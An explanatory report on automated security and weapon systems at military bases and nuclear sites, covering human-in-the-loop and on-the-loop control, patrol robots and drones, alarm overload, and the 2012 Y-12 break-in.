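# Automated systems on military bases and in weapons infrastructure, and how people control them

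## What is automated on military bases, and how people supervise it

Military bases, nuclear weapons sites and guarded borders rely on machines for work that sentries, clerks and gun crews used to do. Sensors watch fences, card readers open doors, controllers run pumps and generators, robots and drones patrol, and some guns and missile batteries can track a target and fire at it without anyone pulling a trigger. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's standard on human factors (how people work with equipment), gives a common definition of automation as the "independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" where a human formerly did the job. A lock that reads a card and a gun that shoots down rockets both fit that definition, but they differ in how much harm a wrong action does and how long a person has to prevent it.

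Automated machines on military bases differ in what they can physically do. The simplest only sense and report. A fence sensor, for example, raises an alarm, and nothing else happens until a guard responds. Patrol robots and drones also move, so they can stray or hit things. Other machines unlock doors, start pumps and turn valves. The computers, sensors and valves that run a base's fuel, power, water and buildings make up its facility-related control system. Some machines help aim a weapon. One example is the remote weapon station, a mounted gun with cameras that a person aims and fires from another place. A small group, mostly air defences, can also fire automatically.

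### The control chain

These machines have much the same chain of parts. The Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025), the US military's design rules for alarms, door controls and cameras, describes most of that chain for an ordinary perimeter, so the first example is a stretch of fence at night.

Intrusion detection starts with a sensor, such as a fence cable that picks up vibration or a ground radar that picks up the frequency shift a moving object causes in the radar's echo. The rules require a sensor to detect at least 95% of intrusion attempts in its coverage area, with 99% as the goal. Software then combines successive detections into a track of one object, with its position and direction. Ground radar can follow several objects at once, but it detects a crawling person consistently only at short range.

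The next step is to classify the moving object, which may be a person, a truck or a deer. Software can attempt this from video, but for most fences and buildings the Department of Defense rates such software below ordinary sensors on detection, nuisance alarms and cost. A guard therefore usually looks at a camera image and decides. Classification is easier at a door, where the system only has to compare a card with a list of authorised people.

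A decision rule turns the classification into an action. The rule can be as simple as sounding the alarm if a sensor trips while its zone is armed, or releasing the lock if the card matches. An actuator, such as a lock, a gate motor, a valve or a gun mount, does the physical work. A fence alarm has no actuator beyond its own signal and depends on guards to deal with the intruder.

The operator follows all this at a console. Most buildings on US bases have no guard on duty around the clock, so their alarms should usually go to a central monitoring station that serves the whole base. With a wide-area sensor such as radar, the operator typically sees the object's location and movement on a site map or aerial photograph, next to live video from a nearby camera. A communications link connects sensor, computer and console, and any break in it must show on the console immediately. Designers may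 not use wireless intrusion sensors. The rules recommend that the whole alarm system work at least 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. The door system logs each event with its time and date, and security staff can search the log by door, person or period.

A gun system that defends a base against rockets has the same parts. Radar detects and tracks objects, software classifies them, a rule determines whether each one counts as a threat, and the gun is the actuator. The system works much faster than a fence alarm, and nobody can undo its last step, firing the gun.

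### In the loop and on the loop

People choose the sensors, write the decision rule and draw the zones, and they can read the log afterwards. But the part of this chain that matters for supervision is between the decision rule and the actuator.

With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. At a remotely operated base gate, for example, a guard at a distant console sees the driver on camera, checks the driver's identity and then manually opens the gate, which stays shut if the guard does not respond. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some air-defence guns and missile batteries on bases have such a mode because a rocket or missile may arrive before a crew could approve each shot. The crew watch the display and can order the weapon to hold fire, but it keeps firing if they do not intervene.

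The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, matches these two arrangements to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised classes of weapon in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update of that directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

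One machine performs many actions, and some may be more automated than others. A patrol robot may steer itself but be unable to unlock a door. A remote gun may keep its aim on a moving target automatically but fire only when a person presses the trigger. Calling either machine as a whole "autonomous" or "human-controlled" doesn't show which actions a person controls. Human-factors researchers similarly split automation into stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and ask how far each one is automated.

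### One machine, two modes

The remote gate can also run without the guard. The same door-control system can signal the gate motor to open as soon as a card matches its database. A base can switch the gate from the guard's button to the card reader without replacing any hardware, and then no person approves each entry. US bases can already vary such settings. For example, a door may accept a card alone during the working day but require a card and a PIN at night or whenever the threat level rises.

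Weapons work in the same way, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains using the example of the Altius, a drone from the US arms maker Anduril. The Altius can recognise and track targets by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a possible target, an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. The system's design and standing procedure therefore put the human in the loop.

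An outsider may therefore be unable to tell from the hardware which mode a military has used. Just Security recounts such a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. A 2021 United Nations report described its possible use in Libya, without a data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously there. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator performs its strike missions in full. The mission log and the crew's orders might resolve the disagreement, but examining the drone alone could not.

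Technology still limits how people can supervise a weapon. A drone without software to recognise targets cannot attack them unsupervised, and a drone out of radio contact cannot receive approval for an attack. Many restrictions on use also exist because the technology has known weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and to unexpected surroundings. Within those limits, a change of orders is enough to change the person's role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg News report, covers an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions under human monitoring. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine is describing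 future systems and the official current practice, though the official's statement does not specify which decisions count as critical.

### Four safeguards

Designers and commanders also add protections that do not depend on a supervisor noticing every error.

Limits on area and time are the most basic controls. Staff can arm and disarm each zone of a perimeter separately, and a standard zone covers about 100 metres of fence. A patrol robot can have a boundary on its map, and a weapon can have a sector and a period in which it may fire. The Congressional Research Service reports that US policy requires tests of whether a weapon system completes its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Such limits apply even when nobody is watching, but they do not protect a friendly aircraft or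 a civilian car inside the boundary.

A stop command ends an action in progress. It works only if the link is working and the action is slow enough to interrupt. An operator can stop a robot mid-route or a gun between bursts, but cannot recall a round that has been fired. The designer must also consider what state the machine stops in. A stationary robot is mostly harmless, but a valve that shuts suddenly while fuel is flowing fast can send a pressure surge along the pipe.

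Communication links can fail, so each machine needs a set behaviour for when it loses contact. The first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, listed degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, along with human error, coding errors and cyber attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The right behaviour depends on the machine. Door controllers on US bases have their own processor and memory, so they keep checking cards when the connection to the central computer is down. The risk is small, though they might admit someone whose access the base revoked an hour ago. A patrol robot might stop where it is or drive home. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a drone that flies into its target and explodes, could lose their data connection and still pursue a target that an operator had selected, according to Just Security.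 This is more dangerous, because nobody can call off the attack if, for example, a bus pulls up beside the target.

Two-person approval means that two people must agree before the machine acts, so that one mistaken or disloyal person cannot trigger it. Bases also have a "two-man rule" for entering secure areas. Under this rule, as described in the Department of Defense design document, door software refuses to admit a lone cardholder to an empty area and lets the first two people in only together. This guarantees a witness in the room, but neither person has approved anything. Two-person approval protects well against disloyalty and accidental actions, but less well against a faulty sensor, because both people may be looking at the same wrong information.

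### What a supervisor needs

Supervision works only if the person supervising has the information, time and authority to intervene. This applies both when a system needs a person's approval before it acts ("in the loop") and when it acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in ("on the loop").

The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy calls for weapon interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators" and for training in what the system can and cannot do. On a perimeter, the operator's most important source of information is a camera, which lets them describe the apparent cause of an alarm to the response force before it arrives. Without a camera, somebody usually has to go and look for the cause.

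Too many alarms can make good information less useful. A nuisance alarm has a harmless cause, such as an animal or the wind. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons plants, also requires that the cause be known (Department of Energy's *Nuisance Alarm*). An alarm with no known cause is a false alarm, and the Department of Energy's *False Alarm* lists loose connections, power faults and failing components among the possible causes. The two types call for different repairs, such as clearing brush from a fence line for nuisance alarms or fixing a bad cable for false alarms.

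The Department of Defense allows a sensor on an outdoor perimeter three nuisance alarms and one false alarm a day, as many as it allows an indoor sensor in a month. For wide-area sensors such as radar, the daily limits are 15 nuisance alarms and three false alarms. A three-kilometre perimeter would have about 30 zones of standard length. If each zone had one perimeter sensor and every sensor reached its limit, the operator would face 120 alarms a day, or one every 12 minutes, none of them caused by an intruder. According to *Reducing Nuisance Alarms* (2022), an article in the trade magazine Campus Security Today, even a relatively low rate can lead operators to ignore real alarms because they assume that these are false too. This is plausible, because on a fence that an intruder tries once in several years, an operator who dismissed every alarm without checking it would be right almost every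 time.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It develops after a long run of correct answers, whereas repeated pointless alarms lead operators to distrust the equipment. The same operator can show both habits, dismissing alarms from the fence sensors while trusting the label "hostile" on a radar track. Automation bias is especially harmful when a human is in the loop, because the operator may start approving by reflex, without really deciding, and the log will still show a human decision.

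The second condition is time. For most US alarm systems, the Department of Defense accepts a delay of 3 to 10 seconds between the sensor's activation and the alarm at the console. An intruder running at five metres a second covers 15 to 50 metres in that time, and the operator must still look at the picture, judge it and call the guards. Fences, locks and open ground give them more time, but only if they delay the intruder after detection. These barriers don't slow an incoming rocket, so commanders who expect one have reason to put the human on the loop. The supervisor may then have a few seconds to recognise a mistake and stop it, which may be too little time to intervene in practice.

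Authority is the third condition, and a crew can lack it even with excellent equipment. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems, the sensors and weapons that detect, identify and stop small unmanned aircraft. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, one of its principles is that delivering a system is a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which takes personnel, policies, permissions and training as well as hardware. The memorandum speeds up approvals for fielding but doesn't change the existing rules on operational use. Hegseth was concerned about crews who have the equipment but are not allowed to use it. Crews can also lack the authority to stop a system that is already acting. If only a distant commander can order it to stop, an operator who sees an error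 has to use the remaining seconds to telephone for that order.

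## Patrol robots and drones at nuclear sites and air bases

The Nevada National Security Site, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, covers more than 1,360 square miles, according to Route Fifty's *Robots guard nuclear test site*. Guarding its remote corners with fixed equipment means installing towers, lights and cameras and digging trenches for their cables. On 30 September 2010 the site began using an unarmed robot vehicle instead, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *HSS Helps Pioneer “Robot” Patrol Technology*. Beidel's *Robots become nuclear site's junkyard dogs* describes its first job as watching 25 acres of underground pits holding classified government material.

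The vehicle belongs to the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS), a joint Army and Navy project. Work began in 1989 on an indoor version for warehouses, while the guard force was shrinking, according to *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, a 1999 account by Laird, Everett and fellow Navy engineers on the project. General Dynamics developed the outdoor vehicle used in Nevada. It has a top speed of 20 mph and can run for more than half a day without refuelling, according to *New Robots Improve Security While Reducing Costs* (2010), a press release from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency bought and tested one vehicle in 2009, acquired two more from the Army in 2010, and planned to have all three on patrol within six months.

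### How the vehicle patrols

*Command and Control for Mixed Manned and Unmanned Security Forces*, a 2003 Navy paper by Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues, describes how an MDARS vehicle patrols. The vehicle drives between fixed points along paths that people have laid out. When it reaches one point, the control software picks another at random and sends it there. The patrol continues until an event interrupts it or a guard takes over. An intruder who studies the patrols for a week can learn the paths but can't predict when the vehicle will come. Guards can also schedule the vehicle's work, such as a random patrol of one quarter of a base from 9 p.m. on Tuesdays and an inventory check of another quarter from midnight.

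The outdoor prototype found its position by satellite navigation and avoided obstacles automatically, and a guard could also drive it by remote control, according to *Radar Based Intruder Detection For A Robotic Security System*. Gizmodo's *These Autonomous Patrol Cars Keep Watch Over Our Nuclear Stockpiles* reports that the later vehicle has sensors including laser ranging and thermal imaging and can spot an intruder 200 metres away.

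The vehicle also carries a radio device that reads electronic tags. Each crate's tag transmits a stock number, and software compares the numbers with the inventory list and flags anything missing or out of place. In Nevada the vehicles also use tags to keep track of gates, locks and other barriers. Laird and colleagues tested the method in a warehouse. In the hardest arrangement, with tags wedged between stacked crates of rifles, the reader detected 50 of 52 tags. The robot estimated the locations of 117 tags with an average error of about 15 feet. The system checks only the tags, so it would not detect a theft if the thief emptied a crate and left the tag behind.

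Guards monitor the vehicles from a console with two kinds of display. One shows every vehicle on a map, and the other shows a single vehicle's camera picture and controls. When a vehicle detects people, they appear on the map, and the guard clicks on each detection to mark it as acknowledged, rejected or authorised. The guard can choose a person for the cameras to follow, speak to them through the vehicle's loudspeaker, and send a patrol. When the patrol arrives, the guard can hand over control of the vehicle to it.

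### Supervision by exception

Under supervision by exception, a machine works alone and alerts a person only when it meets something it cannot handle. In MDARS, the software ranks each hazard or suspected intrusion by priority and opens the single-vehicle display so the guard can act. ExecutiveGov reported that, in a Marine Corps test of MDARS, the project's manager said the operator can come back to the control station after an alert and decide what to do, so the operator may be away from the console when the alert arrives.

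A human therefore supervises the driving at most (on the loop), but makes the decisions about responding to an intruder (in the loop), because an unarmed vehicle can do little except watch and talk until somebody decides to send guards.

The arrangement depends on the machine recognising exceptions. If its sensors miss an intruder, it does not call the guard, who then has no reason to look. False alarms waste the guard's time. The fullest public evidence on them comes from a trial of the indoor robot at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama, from March to October 1998. One robot usually patrolled a warehouse, with another as backup.

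Many of the exceptions that Laird and colleagues describe came from conditions in the warehouse or faults in the system, not from intruders. Cracks in the floor jolted the robot hard enough to trip its bumper switch, and it stopped until a guard pressed a button to resume. When workers moved some crates by less than a foot, the robot, which steered by them, veered off course and treated the next crates as obstacles. Dust from worn electrical contacts caused short circuits that made the sensors report intruders with high certainty when nobody was there. A scheduling fault could put both robots on their chargers at once, leaving the warehouse without a patrol.

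The guards had about two hours of training, which the engineers later judged far too little. During training, the guards said they couldn't place the building shown on the console's map because the map left out the buildings around it. Some guards used the system often, while others refused to use it. However, the control software never crashed, robots got lost only three times after the handover to the guards, and the sensors reliably detected intruders at 30 metres, three times the required distance. These findings come from the developers themselves. Their frankness about faults makes the findings more credible, but they give no count of false alarms. The trial stopped in November 1998 for what the engineers call "programmatic reasons".

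### How many robots one guard can watch

Carroll and colleagues wrote that one guard could oversee up to 255 vehicles and sensors with the MDARS software. *Controlling Multiple Security Robots in a Warehouse Environment*, a 1994 paper by Everett, Gilbreath and colleagues, gave the limit as 32 robots, with eight planned at first. Gizmodo gives 16 vehicles per control centre, and Nevada had three vehicles. The software's limit of 255 is theoretical, since computing power and radio bandwidth would limit the number sooner, and a guard's attention is a separate limit.

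Researchers call the number of robots that one person can control the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it in 2003 as one measure of how much attention robots demand. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

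Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore its performance. If a patrol robot runs for 30 minutes between calls and each call takes the guard 3 minutes, one guard can handle at most 30 / 3 + 1 = 11 robots. Each robot occupies the guard for 3 minutes of its 33-minute cycle, so 11 robots take up all of the guard's time.

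If each call takes 3 minutes, one guard could handle 255 robots only if each robot ran for 762 minutes, or nearly 13 hours, between calls. The Nevada vehicle runs for about that long before it needs fuel.

No real guard post would reach the maximum of eleven robots, because it leaves the guard no free time and assumes that each robot calls the moment the previous call ends. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the guard within that limit lowers the maximum to seven, on the same assumptions. The table shows the guard's workload on an ordinary night and the delay if every robot calls at once.

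| Robots | Share of the guard's time on an ordinary night | Wait for the last robot if all call at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 6 minutes |
| 7 | 64% | 18 minutes |
| 11 | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 16 | more than the guard has | 45 minutes |

Calls can overlap even when nothing is wrong. With five robots calling at random moments, the guard would be busy less than half the time, but about one call in three would arrive while the guard was handling another. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn manual tasks with occasional human help, estimates that one person shared among ten such robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

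An attack is the worst case, because the calls then have a common cause. If intruders cross a perimeter at several places, or set off sensors at ten places to hide an entry at an eleventh, all 11 robots may call within a minute. The last one waits half an hour, long enough for a person walking at 1.5 metres a second to cover 2.7 kilometres. Ranking the calls by priority helps little when all of them report an intruder. Both times in the formula also get worse. If the robots need attention again after 6 minutes, and each call takes 6 minutes because the guard is also talking to the response force, the formula gives 6 / 6 + 1 = 2 robots. A sensible guard would abandon the queue and raise a general alarm, but by then the robots are no longer showing the response force where to go, which is their most useful job.

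Cummings and Mitchell tested how much delays of this kind reduce the number of drones one person can supervise. They had 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission, with three people at each of four levels of automation. A drone in trouble waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Adding these waits to the formula lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%.

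The 36% drop came at the highest level of automation, where the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators lost track of what was happening even at that level. If the same reductions applied to the 11 patrol robots, one guard could handle seven at best and three or four at worst. This is only a rough guide, because the percentages come from 12 subjects in one simulated mission and could easily be different elsewhere.

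The inputs are also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, a 2004 study with simulated robots, Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. The results were too high because real users stepped in earlier, when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust the robot. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, since the user must check all of them, choose one and recall what it was doing before solving any problem. Past some point, extra robots add nothing and may get in the way. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues proposed a model that they say is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

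Thirty minutes between calls may also be too high an estimate for drones. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, found in its pilot tests that each drone needed its operator about every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, and each period of manual control lasted about 38 seconds.

### Savings claims and length of service

The National Nuclear Security Administration estimated that MDARS would avoid $6 million in spending on towers, cameras, lights and cabling, plus $1 million a year in guard and maintenance costs. Route Fifty reported these as savings for each robot. The press release is ambiguous because it attributes the $6 million to "the robot" and the $1 million to "the robots", while a Department of Energy note attributes both to MDARS as a whole. Three vehicles would avoid $18 million in construction spending if the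 estimate is for each robot, or $6 million if it is for the whole system.

The figures are the agency's forecasts, which it published within days of the first patrol. They compare the robots with equipment the site had not built, so their accuracy depends on whether the site would have built all of it. Gizmodo later described the $1 million a year as money already saved, but the agency does not appear to have published an audit to support this.

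It is also unclear how long the robots served in Nevada. In March 2014 Robohub still described them as guarding the site, which suggests at least about three and a half years of use. This makes Nevada the clearest case of lasting use among the ground robots described here. Gizmodo said the Marine Corps would adopt MDARS at Twentynine Palms in California, but ExecutiveGov reported only a test there. In November 2015 Army engineers used two MDARS vehicles in a research demonstration, according to the U.S. Army's *New Autonomous Robot Extends Communication Beyond Line-of-sight* (2015). No public account seems to say when or why the Nevada patrols ended. The reason could be cost, worn-out parts, a better alternative or poor performance, but no published evidence supports one over the others.

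### Legged robots at Tyndall

Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, which was rebuilding after Hurricane Michael, tried a different kind of patrol robot. The Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics, walks on four legs and can cross ground that stops a wheeled vehicle. *Computerized canines to join Tyndall AFB* (Price) describes a demonstration there in November 2020. The sergeant in charge of the base's electronic sensors was to set each robot's patrol path and monitor it. Staff in the base's operations centre could also drive a robot using a virtual-reality headset, see through its camera and speak to people over a radio attached to it.

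The first robot dogs arrived at Tyndall Air Force Base on 22 March 2021. According to Del Valle, in *Robot dogs arrive at Tyndall AFB*, they can work at temperatures from −40 to 55 °C, crouch to lower their centre of gravity, and lift their legs higher to step over things. Waters, in *Hanscom teams support testing of A.I. and ‘robotic dogs’ at Tyndall*, reports four prototypes, each with 14 sensors, including thermal and infrared cameras. Immersive Wisdom supplied the command software, Vanguard, which was to offer a semi-autonomous mode and a mode in which a person drives. The robots also came with a control pad and joystick.

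The base's public affairs office presented the robots as a first for the US military. But Johanna Lewis, the programme manager on the Air Force team testing them, told Waters that people who saw the robots walking around assumed they were a finished product, when much development and testing remained. Her team wanted the robots to send useful sensor data to the operations centre while on patrol. It had issued a $1 million order for the work, which was due to expire that September, and expected testing to continue until the autumn.

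The Air Force does not appear to have published the results, so there is no way to know how often a robot needed help, how many intruders the robots detected or missed, or whether the four robots saved any guard time. Del Valle's article describes integrating them into the base's security squadron, but the evidence supports only a trial. Legged robots have spread since then. *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024), a Military.com report, says they help with perimeter security at sensitive installations, among other jobs, but gives no figures on their performance.

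### Drones that launch from docks

A docked drone waits in a fixed station and takes off by remote command or when a sensor raises an alarm, so it can check the alarm quickly without anyone having to carry it out and launch it. According to the Washington Examiner's *US military sites deploy drones for security as recruitment fluctuates* (2026), the drone can investigate before the base sends troops, which could relieve the kind of alarm overload that preceded the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant. The newspaper says operators still decide how to respond. Much of its account comes from Skydio, which makes the drones.

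In 2026 Skydio announced an order worth more than $9 million from US Air Forces Central, the air component of the US command for the Middle East, for docks and X10 drones to protect American airbases there. Skydio says a drone can launch in under 20 seconds, send live normal and thermal video to the base's defence centre, and keep the scene in view until the incident is over. One operator manages several drones at once. DroneXL (2026) reported the order in April and said that US bases in the region had been under attack since 28 February.

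The announcement is a primary source for the order, but it comes from the seller. It doesn't include the number of docks, the names of the bases or any results. According to the announcement, this is the first time the Air Force has used the company's docks to protect bases overseas, so there were no earlier results from such use to report. The U.S. Air Force's *332 ESFS sUAS division launches first quadcopter in AFCENT history* documents a simpler use in the region, in which an airman on a team that patrols base perimeters flew a Skydio drone with a hand controller in November 2025. In the United States, the Minnesota-based 133rd Security Forces Squadron trained eight airmen in 2023 to fly an earlier Skydio model at Camp Ripley.

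The case for docks is strong when there is a single alarm on a quiet night, because a drone can put a camera overhead in under a minute, compared with ten for a patrol car, and a wasted flight does little harm. It is much less clear whether one operator can manage several drones during an attack. Automatic launch saves a few seconds of work per take-off, but the launched drones all send video at once, and somebody has to watch and judge each stream. In the fan-out formula, neglect time therefore drops close to zero just when the base most needs the drones. Skydio does not specify how many drones its claim about a single operator covers, or under what load, and no independent test of this arrangement on a military base appears to be public.

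### Legged robots with guns

None of the patrol machines described so far carried a weapon in service, though their developers had considered arming them. Carroll and colleagues reported that the MDARS console had controlled less-than-lethal munitions in demonstrations by 2003, and they mentioned adding lethal and less-than-lethal weapons to the vehicle in future. The Department of Energy had to correct a website that said the Nevada robots carried live missiles.

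The Army has put rifles on the Vision 60, the model of legged robot that Tyndall tried. In July 2023 its weapons developers were considering a rifle as a possible payload, according to Roaten's *US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry*. In August 2024 an armed Vision 60 took part in Operation Hard Kill, an exercise at Fort Drum in New York on ways to stop small drones. The War Zone's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones* describes an AR-15-type rifle on a small turret at the front of the robot's back, with a large electro-optical sight above it.

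The Army then tested an armed Vision 60 at its Red Sands centre in Saudi Arabia in September 2024, where the gun fired at several static ground targets. Military.com first reported this as a counter-drone test, but corrected the story after the Army said the robot had not served as an anti-drone weapon there. The test shows that the robot can carry a rifle and shoot at stationary targets. It provides no evidence that the robot can hit a drone in flight, or of how it would tell a hostile person from anyone else.

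The Army has not said publicly who decided to fire. Military.com refers to an unspecified AI system that can supposedly identify, track and engage targets, and The Aviationist's *Robot Dogs, UGVs and Apaches Downing Drones with Hellfires* (2024) says the degree of autonomy and the human role are not known. An operator may have triggered every shot, or may have approved a target and left the timing to the software. The hardware alone doesn't show which of these happened, as was also the case with the Kargu-2 drone.

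More is known about a similar test by Marine special operations forces, who had two Vision 60 robots with guns based on a remote weapon station from Onyx Industries. The Defense Post's *US Marines Test Robot Dogs With AI-Enabled Rifles* reports that the system detects targets automatically but needs a human operator's authorisation before it fires at them. This keeps a human in the loop, as with many of the remote-controlled guns on guarded borders. However, the public details came from an official of the company that supplied the gun.

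The Army has not committed to fielding armed legged robots. When Military.com asked about an earlier plan to mount an infantry rifle on one, a spokesman said such demonstrations do not necessarily lead to formal research programmes or investments.

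## The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that holds most of the country's bomb-grade uranium. They splashed human blood on the building, spray-painted slogans and hit the wall with a hammer before guards detained them.

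The main public account is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General published a month after the break-in. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

### Fences and sensors

Daniel Poneman, then deputy secretary of energy, explained at a September 2012 hearing that the protesters had crossed four chain-link fences (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013). The outermost fence ran along a ridge and had no sensors. The other three stood close to the uranium building and had both sensors and cameras. An intruder would set off an alarm by breaching the first of these three and more alarms by moving farther in, and guards would arrive within one or two minutes.

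According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, the guard force knew immediately that several alarms had sounded at the uranium building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. In May 2012, another office of the department had assessed Y-12's alarm system and found a high probability that it would detect intruders. The break-in doesn't contradict that finding, because the assessment didn't cover the rest of the site's security.

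### Cameras

Guards were supposed to use cameras to check these alarms, but a fixed camera covering the protesters' entry point had been out of service for about six months. A feature on another security device had also failed, and nobody knew when. Staff had tested only whether the device was sending a feed, not whether all its features worked. The inspectors thought the failed feature would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

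An officer at a post inside the building, right beside the point of entry, used a different camera that an operator can swivel and zoom. The rules allowed such cameras for checking alarms only if they were locked in position, partly because an intruder can watch which way a moving camera points and stay out of its view. The camera showed the protesters, two of whom had come through a hole in the first of the three inner fences and were cutting the next, but the officer didn't notice them. Schneier's *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities* quotes an article claiming that a guard was chatting instead of watching a working camera, and that 20% of Y-12's cameras were out of order that night. The Inspector General's public report confirms neither detail.

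### Alarm posts and guards

Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking through the gun port or the window. Officers also heard the hammering but assumed it came from maintenance workers. They told the inspectors that workers often turned up at night without warning. The office that supervises the plant's shifts said that night work went through an approval process that included the guard company. The inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts.

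Officers also started their shifts without a list of broken equipment. They often discovered that a camera was not working only when they needed it to check an alarm.

The first officer to reach the scene stayed in his patrol vehicle to take a call from a supervisor. He told the inspectors that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up and "surrendered". He got out but did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander and take things from their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and took control, and a lieutenant locked down the whole protected area.

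Supervisors had used mobile phones to dispatch both men, although site rules made encrypted radio the main means of communication, so other guards could not listen in and investigators had no complete recording. Officials refused to say publicly how long the response took.

A quicker response could also have gone badly. Gregory Friedman, the Inspector General, told Congress that sharpshooters on the guard force might have shot at the three unarmed protesters with a clear view of them. Guards at such a site have to recognise an attack quickly without mistaking unarmed trespassers for attackers.

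### Why the guards expected a false alarm

Friedman testified that "critters and squirrels" and other causes set off a huge number of false alarms, and that the guards had become somewhat numb to them. Public figures for the number of false alarms are poor. One member of Congress mentioned 200 at the hearing, without saying over what period. Another, Loretta Sanchez, put the rate at hundreds a day in a statement printed in the House Committee on Armed Services' *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013).

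A later audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), has better data but gives no daily count. From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35% of the alarms that operators handled in an average month. Authorised people and equipment tests, rather than intruders, presumably caused many of the others, though the audit does not list the causes.

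The effect on a guard is easier to see with round numbers. Suppose that a site has 200 nuisance alarms a day and one real intrusion in five years:

200 × 365 × 5 = 365,000

About one alarm in 365,000 is then real. If one operator is on duty at a time, each handles about 67 alarms per eight-hour shift. An operator who works 220 shifts a year would handle about 14,700 alarms and would expect to see a real intrusion once in 25 years. Checking each alarm for three minutes would take ten hours of work a day across the three shifts. Experience therefore encourages operators to silence alarms without checking them, since this saves time and will rarely mean missing a real intrusion.

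A second sensor of a different type can change these odds. Suppose the 200 daily alarms come evenly from 50 stretches of fence, or four a day from each, and the second sensor on each stretch also gives four nuisance alarms a day. If the two sensors are independent, the chance that the second one trips within the same minute as the first is 4 in 1,440 (the number of minutes in a day), or 1 in 360. Across all 50 stretches, such coincidences would happen about 1,000 times in five years, or roughly once every two days, which is rare enough for a guard to take each one seriously.

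The table also shows what happens if the sensors are not fully independent. It assumes that each sensor detects 95% of intruders, the Department of Defense's minimum.

| What raises the alarm | Harmless alarms in five years | Intrusions detected |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 365,000 | 95% |
| Two sensors within a minute, fully independent | about 1,000 | 90% |
| Two sensors within a minute, but 1 harmless cause in 20 trips both | about 19,000 | 90% |

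A deer or a storm can trip both sensors, and if even a small share of false alarms have such shared causes, most of the benefit of combining the sensors is lost. Pairing sensors with different weaknesses helps, such as adding a radar that is unaffected by wind to a fence cable that is disturbed by it. Requiring both sensors to trip also means missing more intruders, so a safer design keeps single alarms but lists double alarms first. The software has to combine the alarms, because showing every alarm from both sets of sensors would give the operator 400 a day instead of 200.

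The odds of 1 in 365,000 apply to a single uncorroborated alarm. On the night of the break-in, the guards had several alarms, a camera image, a local alarm at the building and the sound of hammering. Any one of these could have had a harmless cause, but almost certainly not all of them together. Different officers handled different pieces of this evidence, and nobody put them together in time.

### Six months without a camera

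Federal officials and B&W Y-12, the company that ran the plant, both received a daily report of all degraded equipment, including the broken camera. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, neither worked out how the combined failures affected the security of any one area.

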